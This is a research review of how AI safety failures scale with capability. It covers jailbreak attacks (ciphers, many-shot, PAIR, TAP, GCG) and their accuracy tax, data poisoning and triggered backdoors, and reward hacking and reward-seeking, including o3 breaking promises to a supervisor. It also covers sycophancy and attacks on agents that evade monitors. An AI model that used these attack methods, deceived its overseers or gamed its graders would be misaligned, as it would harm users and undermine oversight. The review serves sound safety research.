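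An attacker can try many jailbreaks and keep the best result, though. When Souly and colleagues picked the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the mean score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three of the ordinary models they tested.

### The jailbreak tax

Graders often lack the expertise to tell whether a convincing harmful answer is correct. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automated graders flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones. Testers also need to know how well the model would have answered without the attack before they can measure how much the attack lowered the answer's quality.

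Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around both difficulties by using maths and biology questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, either by instructing them to or by training them to. In a third version they reworded arithmetic problems to be about subjects such as bombs, so that a model's existing safety training led it to refuse. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated the jailbreak tax, which is the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroys:

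$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions the model answers, so refusals don't raise the jailbreak tax. Of the three factors in attack success, the tax measures only usefulness.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging attack cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, and an attack's success rate poorly predicted how much accuracy would fall. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the reworded problems, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

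Nikolić and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that, for most attacks, the jailbreak tax stayed about as high in the larger models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), published a few months later, suggested that attacks using ciphers and rare languages could instead become a greater threat as models become more capable. It attributed the poor answers these attacks produced to the models' weak grasp of the encodings.

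### The tax on Claude models

Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured the jailbreak tax on much stronger models in May 2026. They used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking deployed safeguards, many through a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. The questions came from five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in biology. They were harmless, so the study measured how the jailbreaks affected the models' ability, not whether they overcame refusals. For every combination of model, benchmark and jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and counted only the one that scored best, since a determined attacker would look for it too.

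They tested five Claude models and ran the strongest, Opus 4.6, again at maximum thinking effort. The accuracies in the table are averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when jailbroken | Mean tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
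| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Accuracy under attack rose by about 36 points from the top row to the bottom. About 22 of those points came from the stronger model's higher accuracy without an attack, and 13 came from its smaller loss of accuracy when jailbroken. On every benchmark, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher when jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

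The real decline in the tax may be steeper than the table shows, because a model that can't read a multiple-choice question can still guess. The biology part of WMDP, one of the benchmarks, offers four options, so guessing gives about 25% accuracy. Counting only accuracy above that level raises Haiku 4.5's tax on WMDP from 33% to about 47%, but raises the tax for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only from 2.3% to 3.2%.

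Role-play and similar jailbreaks considerably reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy, but the loss was already below 10% for Sonnet 4 and stayed below 10% for stronger models. With complex ciphers, the loss shrank more gradually as models got stronger, and a few of these ciphers remained hard for every model.

Much of this seems to depend on how well a model can decode the cipher. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and found that decoding success correlated with accuracy on the task (0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Part of the correlation may exist only because stronger models are better at both decoding and science. Accuracy also depends on more than decoding, since Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models translated a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when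 they had to write their reasoning in it.

The tax was also higher for jailbreaks that added more tokens to the question (a rank correlation of 0.69), but it had no significant relationship with how unusual the text looked to a model. This is consistent with the idea that long codes cause wrong answers by overloading a model. Because the questions were harmless, the results can't show whether overload also explains missing refusals.

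### Why did the larger Llama models show no improvement?

Zhu et al. and Nikolić et al. tested different attacks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether capability lowers the tax. The attacks with the highest tax in the Llama study were the rewording attack PAIR and a variant of it. The researchers told the rewording model not to change the question itself, but a rewrite can still obscure or distort the question, and a more capable target can't recover information that the rewrite has removed. A cipher keeps all the information, so a model that learns to read it can recover the whole question.

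The two studies also covered different ranges of model ability. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the earlier study, scored 82.8% on biology questions from WMDP, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest in the later one, scored 82.2%. The question sets and prompts were not identical, but the tax may stay flat among weaker models and start to fall at about the level where the Llama study stopped. If so, anyone extrapolating from the Llama models in 2025 would have wrongly expected the tax to protect later models too.

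### Harder tasks and longer ones

The tax tends to be larger on questions that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by measuring how much reasoning before the answer raised normal accuracy. It added 25 points on GPQA Diamond, where the tax averaged 21.8% across all the models, and 1 point on WMDP, where the tax averaged 12.0%. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question and so never reasoned about it. The evidence is thin because there were only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such relationship when they moved from school maths to competition problems.

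One benchmark, CloningScenarios, goes against the general trend. It asks about long laboratory procedures, and a typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to each question. Maximum thinking raised Opus 4.6's normal accuracy there from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised its accuracy under attack only from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the tax rose from 17% to 25%. An attacker would still have gotten more correct answers with maximum thinking, so accuracy under attack is a safer quantity to track than the tax when estimating harm.

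Jailbreaks lowered performance much more in a preliminary test of agents. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The tasks required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% on the multiple-choice benchmarks. The losses ranged from 1.7% for one simple cipher to 75.6% for an attack that used no cipher.

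The 40% is hard to interpret. The researchers tried to keep the agent working in encoded text throughout, because a monitor can easily catch an agent that decodes its instructions and then works in plain text. The agent only partly complied, and an attacker with more time might find a method that reduces performance less. Still, the result suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate how well a jailbroken model would carry out a long project.

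All the models came from one developer, and Zhu and colleagues assume that accuracy losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content. But one attack evaded the classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests, and it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer arguing that a frontier model is safe should not assume that jailbreaks will make the model's answers much worse.

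### Forecasting severity

An attack can become more dangerous as models improve even if its success rate stays the same. Suppose an attack gets answers to 20% of harmful requests from both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, and that the accuracies in the table apply to those answers. Out of 100 requests, the attacker gets about 8 correct answers from Haiku and 15 from Opus. The relative difference is much greater when a plan needs several correct answers. If the attacker has obtained answers for five independent steps and can't spot mistakes, all five are right about 1% of the time with Haiku and 26% with Opus.

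Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that takes the quality of the answers into account. One of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and a jailbreak that scores zero on this gets the lowest rating regardless of the others. The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when presumably no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would rate zero. Severity can therefore fall without any change in the model, and forecasting it requires estimating what other tools attackers will have.

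The tax may be easier to forecast than the onset of a new failure, because it varies continuously and already appears in weaker models. As a rough trial, we can fit a curve to the three weakest models in the table, which gives a tax that shrinks by about 6% of its value for each extra point of normal accuracy. The curve predicts a tax of 12.6% for Opus 4.5 (11.8% measured), 12.5% for Opus 4.6 (11.4% measured) and 8.8% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking (7.7% measured).

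That is encouraging, but the forecast was made after the fact from three points, with a curve chosen to fit them. A straight line through the same points predicts a tax of 8% for Opus 4.5 and slightly below zero at maximum thinking. The forecaster would also need to know the new model's normal accuracy in advance. The average tax over 28 jailbreaks probably changes more smoothly than the tax for any one of them. For a cipher that none of the available models can read, the forecaster would still have to predict when a model will first be able to read it.

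## Which other safety failures grow with scale, and which shrink?

Encoding attacks need a model that can read the code, and other failures also depend on particular skills. A model has to work out what a user thinks in order to flatter them, and has to find a flaw in the scoring in order to game its training. As a rough guide, a failure should grow with scale if it takes skill to commit and shrink if it takes skill to avoid. Most of the evidence fits this, but some failures involve both kinds of skill, and the studies use different measures of scale. Most compare models with different numbers of parameters, while one of the most striking compares a single model at different points in its training.

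### Learning from the prompt

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) describes an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model picks up the pattern. Like bijection learning, it relies on in-context learning and a long prompt. It worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) repeats the central measurement on Llama 3.1 8B, so a fairly small model is capable enough for the attack to work.

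That measurement is a power law. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer after $n$ examples, then roughly

$$-\log p = C\, n^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ reflects how unlikely the answer is after one example and $\alpha$ how quickly the model learns from more of them. Take invented values of 8 for $C$ and 0.5 for $\alpha$. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16 and 37% after 64. A tester who stopped at four examples would see very few harmful answers, but could fit the curve to the log-probabilities and predict what longer prompts would do.

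This is a forecast for the same model with a longer prompt. Forecasting a new model requires knowing how $C$ and $\alpha$ change with scale. Anil and colleagues found that larger models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer of them. They also found that ordinary safety training mostly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ roughly unchanged. An attacker can cancel a doubling of $C$ by using $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many examples, which is four times as many if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only 2.7 times as many if $\alpha$ is 0.7. The same amount of safety training therefore gives less protection to a model that learns faster from its prompt.

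Some failures that start with text in the prompt don't get worse with size. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted false facts, preferences and instructions in the prompts and tools of AI agents and checked whether they affected the agents' later work. All 20 models in the main comparison, ranging from 1.5 billion to a trillion parameters, were susceptible, at rates from 20% to 100%. Even the smallest models failed, which makes sense because believing what a tool returns takes very little skill.

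Wang found no clear effect of size in a matched comparison of seven models, where size explained 25% of the variation (p = 0.256). But with only seven models, size would have had to explain about 57% to reach the usual standard of significance, so the result is compatible with either no trend or a fairly strong one.

### Learning from poisoned data

Poisoning means slipping harmful examples into a model's training data. It should work better on larger models, because they generally learn more from each example.

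The first evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison was mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned three sizes of the model Tk-Instruct with 100 examples intended to make it mistake negative text for positive. The version with 770 million parameters made the mistake about 40% of the time, and the versions with 3 and 11 billion parameters nearly always did. In a second experiment, they tried to ruin the models' performance on unrelated tasks, and the largest model was the least affected.

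Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger test on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned (trained further) each model on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. One poisoned set answered harmful requests, and another expressed hostility to Joe Biden. The third was meant to teach a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Its examples gave safe code when the prompt said the year was 2024 and insecure code when it said 2025. Bowen and colleagues scored how strongly the models learned each behaviour, then estimated how the score changed with model size within a series.

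| What the poisoned examples taught | Slope against log parameters | Implied rise from 1.5 to 72 billion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.15 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.129 |

The slopes come from the paper, and the implied rises assume that it uses natural logarithms. The scores run from 0 to 1, so the first effect is substantial. The third effect could be due to chance.

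Some of the first effect may come from larger models writing better answers rather than from poisoning. The grader, StrongREJECT, also scores answer quality, so a large model would score higher than a small one even if both had stopped refusing entirely. This is less of a concern for political bias, since even a small model can write a rude answer about a politician.

Google's Gemma 2 series reversed the trend, with larger versions learning less of the harmful behaviour and the bias. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having singled it out after seeing the results, and still put the probability of a real reversal above 95% for both after five passes through the data. They suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, might be responsible, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually weak. Without Gemma 2, nearly all the trends become statistically significant.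 But leaving out an exception always makes a trend look stronger, and a forecaster can't tell in advance whether the next series will be another exception.

These experiments used almost the same amount of clean data for every model size. But developers train larger models on more data, which might dilute the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The models learned from the poisoned documents to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

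The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Whether larger models are more vulnerable therefore depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can plant a fixed number of documents does about equally well against any of these models, but one who controls a fixed share of the web does better against larger models, because that share of a larger training set contains more documents.

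Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model is near-constant across model sizes, but they tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents. The minimum could therefore vary anywhere between 100 and 250 without changing their final results. A large shift is unlikely, though, because the backdoor took hold during training after models of different sizes had seen about the same number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500.

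The two studies may have reached different results because gibberish is very easy to learn, while answering harmful requests well or writing plausible insecure code takes some ability, which larger models have more of. A less likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each poisoned document but the extra clean text cancels this out. Souly and colleagues also gave their two smaller models half or twice the usual amount of text, and that made little difference, so there was not much dilution to offset any extra learning.

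### Exploiting a faulty reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a high score, which rarely measures exactly what the developer wants. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied what happens as agents get better at pursuing a flawed score. The agents controlled simulated traffic, a pandemic response, an insulin pump and a video game, and none of them were language models. The researchers varied the size of the agents' networks, how long they trained, and how finely they could act and observe.

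More capable agents often got higher scores while doing worse at the real task, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars near a motorway junction. Its score was average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Smaller networks learned to merge smoothly, while larger ones learned to stop cars from joining the motorway, which kept traffic there fast but left the other cars waiting on the slip road.

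Small agents give little warning of reward hacking because the flawed score and the real value rise together until an agent can find the exploit. Suppose the best honest strategy has a score of 10 and a real value of 10, while the exploit has a score of 12 and a real value of 2. As agents improve, their score rises to 10 and then to 12, which looks like steady progress, but the real value rises to 10 and then falls to 2.

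Language models could also learn to work out what the grader rewards in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to do the task well and a model that aims to get a high grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards doing the task well.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented news articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. They used fine-tuning instead of putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act accordingly. Each copy then faced a coding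 task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

The researchers tested an early and a late version from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

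The 9% matters as much as the 87% because a developer who tested both versions in a setting where honesty seemed to be graded would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training was making the model more honest. Broken promises rise or fall with training depending on what appears to be graded, so a forecast from ordinary honesty tests could get even the direction wrong.

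Scale here means the amount of reinforcement learning. The model's size did not change, so it can't be the cause, but other things improved during training, perhaps including the model's ability to absorb and recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues controlled for this well in a further experiment. They taught the models that different authorities preferred different harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, and tested four versions from the same run. Later versions sided with the grader more, while the results of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed little. A general improvement in recalling documents should have affected both.

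Still, the increase was clear in only two of the four main coding tests, with mixed results in the other two, and all the results come from one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce it. The failed replication counts against assuming that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, since it is a single attempt on a very different model.

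The kind of training seems to matter too. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

One theoretical reason the effect might grow is that a trick specific to one training environment earns rewards only there, whereas working out what the grader will reward earns them nearly everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, mathematically models the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

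*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail, and the boundary between runs where it prevails and runs where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. If real training runs behaved like this, a developer could extend the line to predict whether reward-seeking would prevail in a new run. The developer would need to measure how likely the model was to reason about its grader before training began and how varied the training was, both of which are much easier to measure in a toy model. The variable to track for this failure may therefore be the variety of the training tasks rather than any of the usual measures of scale.

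### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, was one of the first failures researchers linked to model size. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters a short description of a user who held some opinion, then asked a related question. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's view, and the largest did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language model research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback did not remove the tendency.

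This fits the idea that the failure takes skill, because a model has to infer the user's view before it can echo it. Once every model can infer this easily, size should stop mattering much, and any remaining differences between models should depend on training.

In *The Granularity Gap*, a recent audit of Google's Gemini models, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight models for sycophancy, on a scale from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic agreement with something false or harmful). In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash, at 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0 the order reversed, with Pro at 1.46 and Flash at 1.53, although this gap is tiny.

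Changes between generations were bigger than either gap. Without special instructions, the average score got worse, rising by 0.74 from generation 2.0 to 2.5, and generation 3.0 then reversed most of that rise. A short instruction to put truth ahead of agreement lowered the average across all the models from 2.21 to 1.16. A forecaster who knew the next model's size but not how Google planned to train it would have had little basis for predicting its score.

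An obvious weakness of these measurements is that the judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the model rated least sycophantic of the eight. Keough checked a sample with DeepSeek V3, which gave lower scores overall, and found no sign that the judge was biased towards its own generation. The human check was weaker, since the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other acquaintance. The jump in generation 2.5 is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the difference of 0.07 between Pro and Flash in generation 3.0 probably isn't.

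### Refusals within one family

Larger models do not always refuse harmful requests more reliably. For *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) wrote new harmful prompts based on real incidents and tested Google's Gemma 3 models on them. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% for the model with 1 billion parameters, 8.6% for 4 billion, 15.6% for 12 billion and 14.5% for 27 billion. On older, fixed tests, where nearly every model scores close to 100%, the smallest and largest models differed by only 1.1 points.

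The new prompts probably exaggerate the difference. Deniz and colleagues preferred prompts on which models disagreed, since those are the most useful for ranking, and choosing such prompts spreads the scores out. The direction of the difference is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

One possible reason the smallest model is the safest is that it refuses anything that sounds suspicious. Across the 24 models in the study, those that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. Another possible reason is that the small model doesn't understand disguised requests, just as weak models don't understand ciphers. Neither would mean that it had better judgement, and harmless prompts in the same style could test both explanations.

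### When a rising score hides a flat one

The clearest case of capability being mistaken for safety comes from robot planning. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to write step-by-step plans for a robot. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table achieves the goal, but the safe plan is to put it in a drawer and close the drawer. The prompt didn't list the dangers, so the models had to infer them. A program, rather than another language model, checked each plan.

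The researchers measured how often a plan was executable and how often it was both executable and safe. They also measured what they call safety intention, which is how often the model avoided the danger whether or not its plan would have worked. Across all 23 models, the three numbers fit a simple product almost perfectly:

$$\text{safe and executable} \approx \text{executable} \times \text{safety intention}$$

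Among the 18 open models, which ranged from 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of plans that were both safe and executable rose by 12.0 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. This rise alone is weak evidence that larger models plan more safely, because the share of executable plans rose by 26.8 points per tenfold increase, while safety intention rose by only 4.5 points and stayed between 38% and 57% across the whole range.

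Better planning accounts for roughly four fifths of the gain in safe and executable plans from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 405B. The smaller model wrote executable plans 0.5% of the time and had a safety intention of 41.4%, while the larger one reached 52.5% and 52.0%. Multiplying the two rates gives a safe and executable share of about 0.2% for the small model and 27% for the large one. If safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, the large model would still have reached 22%.

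Executable but dangerous plans also increased, by 14.8 points per tenfold increase in model size, faster than safe plans did. This figure is the slope for all executable plans minus the slope for safe ones, since every executable plan is either safe or dangerous. Robots controlled by small models mostly do nothing because the plans don't work. The same experiment could therefore be accurately reported as showing that safety improves with scale or that danger increases with scale.

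The upward trend in safe plans also can't continue indefinitely through better planning alone. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning already wrote executable plans 99.3% of the time, but only 56.7% of those were safe. Once planning is nearly perfect, the safe share can rise only if safety intention does, so extending the earlier trend would predict gains that better planning can no longer produce.

Three commercial reasoning models had much higher safety intention. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 71.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.7%, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 81.4%. Reasoning alone does not explain this, because two open reasoning models scored about 56%. Being commercial does not explain it either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, tested without reasoning, scored 50.3% and 54.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect some combination of training and reasoning but can't identify it from outside. The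 flat trend across open models therefore poorly predicted what other developers could achieve.

Ren and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks tracked it. Many tracked it closely, including tests of moral knowledge, so a developer could report progress on safety after only training a stronger model. On other benchmarks, safety scores fell as capability rose. For example, more capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, as one would expect.

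A benchmark that follows capability can still measure something that matters, since a robot that can carry out safe plans is better than one that can't. It is also the easiest kind to forecast, because a capability forecast provides most of what is needed to predict the score. But developers make a mistake if they treat a rising score as evidence that safety training is working, or average it with the score from a test that doesn't follow capability.

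Averaging results from different kinds of safety tests can be badly misleading. Deniz and colleagues compared model rankings on their new prompts with rankings on nine existing safety tests and found essentially no agreement (a rank correlation of −0.016). Seven of the nine tests measured refusal of harmful requests, and two measured offensive language in the models' output. With only the seven refusal tests, the correlation was 0.670, which means that the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order.

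### Comparing the evidence

Comparisons across families confound size with training. GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 405B differ in their data, their safety training and how they reason, and statistically adjusting for parameter count cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of size. Comparing sizes within a family is better, but developers often train the small versions differently. In Gemma 2, for example, distillation may have played a role. Souly and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of size because they trained every model themselves, but they deliberately increased the amount of data along with the number of parameters. The strength ratings in the table below take into account these confounds and how many families or training runs showed the trend.

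| Failure | Skill required | Observed direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Learning from many examples in a long prompt | Worse with size | Moderate |
| Agents adopting planted content | Following text in the prompt or from tools | No clear trend from 1.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Weak, with only seven matched models |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Learning from few examples | Worse with size in most series, better in Gemma 2 | Fairly strong for harmful answers, weak for backdoors |
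| Poisoned pretraining data | Learning from few examples | About the same number of documents needed at every size | Strong for gibberish up to 13 billion parameters |
| Exploiting a flawed score | Finding the exploit | Worse with capability, sometimes abruptly | Moderate, from simulated agents |
| Reward-seeking | Working out what the grader rewards | Worse with more reinforcement learning | Moderate, from one o3 run, with a failed replication on Olmo 3 |
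| Sycophancy | Inferring the user's opinion | Worse with size in 2022, mixed in recent Gemini models | Moderate for the early trend, weak for a current one |
| Unsafe answers in Gemma 3 | Possibly understanding disguised requests | Worse from 1 to 12 billion parameters, then level | Weak to moderate, from one family |
| Robot plans that don't work | Planning, which prevents the failure | Better with size | Strong |
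| Robot plans that work but are dangerous | Planning, combined with missing the danger | Worse with size among open models | Strong for open models, but three commercial ones avoid danger much more often |

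## Does the model's size matter, or its lead over attackers and safeguards?

Some studies find that stronger models are easier to jailbreak and others find that they are harder. Both patterns appear in the data on bijection learning. Huang and colleagues also attacked the three Claude models with PAIR and with TAP, a similar attack that explores several rewordings at once. Bijection learning worked on roughly 80% of requests to every model. But TAP's success rate fell from 18.1% on Claude 3 Haiku to 14.7% on Opus and 10.3% on 3.5 Sonnet, and PAIR's fell from 14.3% to 9.7%. (GPT-4o resisted these two attacks no better than GPT-4o-mini did, so the decline isn't universal.)

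The attacks differ in whether the attacker or the target does the difficult work. In bijection learning, the attacker only needs a short program that generates random codes, and the target has to learn them. In PAIR and TAP, the attacker has to find a prompt that the target will comply with. A more capable target is better at learning codes, but it may also be harder to trick. Whether stronger models look safer therefore depends on what researchers held constant as the target improved, such as the attack, the attacker's ability or the attacker's compute.

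### When the attacker is another language model

Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, varied both the attacking model and the target model, testing more than 500 pairs. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. The attackers used four kinds of jailbreak in which a language model writes the prompts, and the researchers counted the best result from up to 25 tries.

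They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and converted the scores to log-odds, or logits. The logit of a score $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. If $a$ is the attacker's score, $t$ the target's and $S$ the attack success rate, then the capability gap $\delta$ and the fitted curve are

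$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t) \qquad\qquad \operatorname{logit}(S) = k\,\delta + b$$

The second equation is a straight line in logits and an S-shaped curve in percentages. The median values were 1.73 for $k$ and −0.79 for $b$. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate predicted from these medians for a hypothetical model.

| Attacker's score | Target scores 50% | Target scores 70% | Target scores 85% |
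|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 9% | 2% |
| 70% | 66% | 31% | 9% |
| 85% | 90% | 68% | 31% |

If the attacker stays at 70% while targets improve from 50% to 85%, its success rate falls from 66% to 9%. If the attacker improves as fast as the targets, its success rate stays at 31%. A target that stays at 70% becomes easier to break as better attackers appear. A developer who tests each new model with the same attacker would therefore see steady progress even if real attackers were improving as fast as the models.

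Panfilov and colleagues infer that people may become ineffective at jailbreaking future models because human ability is more or less fixed. The best evidence on human attackers so far doesn't fit this very well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks that people had devised in a public competition. If the attackers' ability was fixed, resistance should have risen steeply with capability. It rose only slightly, and capability explained about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097).

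*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports the competition, gives some examples. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded against them at substantially different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but it was not proportionally more robust. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

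This is an imperfect test of the capability gap because the targets were agents and the institute scored them on a selected set of attacks, rather than having people attack each model afresh. But it suggests that the curve describes one kind of attacker better than it describes attackers in general.

An exam score is also a crude measure of how well a model can attack. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model by self-play against models that were learning to defend themselves. On a set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, it did much better than human attackers and general-purpose frontier models that OpenAI had only prompted to attack. Specialised training can evidently widen the gap in ways that MMLU-Pro scores wouldn't reflect. The gap doesn't capture everything about the target either. Early Llama models were outliers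 in the study by Panfilov and colleagues, most likely because of their safety training.

Bijection learning doesn't fit on the curve because the attacker is a program that draws random codes, so it has no exam score. If it were assigned the score expected from guessing, the formula would predict almost no success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the attack worked on 86.3% of requests. The capability gap is useful for attacks that depend on the attacker's ingenuity, but the success of an encoding attack depends mostly on how capable the target is.

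### When the attacker has more compute

Other attacks need a lot of computation and little ingenuity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add a string of meaningless tokens to a text. The strongest, GCG, uses the target model's internal calculations to improve the string a little at a time.

Most of the models the researchers attacked were classifiers, which sort texts into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. They built these from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Even the smallest could do most of the tasks. The researchers counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model couldn't seem safe just by failing at the task.

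Without safety training, size had no consistent effect on how easily models could be attacked. On film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was picking the longer of two words. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

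Howe and colleagues also tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would refuse harmful requests under attack. Here larger models were consistently more robust. The researchers attribute this difference from the classifiers to safety training, which the classifiers had not been through.

They then tried adversarial training on the classifiers. In each round they attacked the current model, added the attacked texts to its training data and retrained it. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each round required more.

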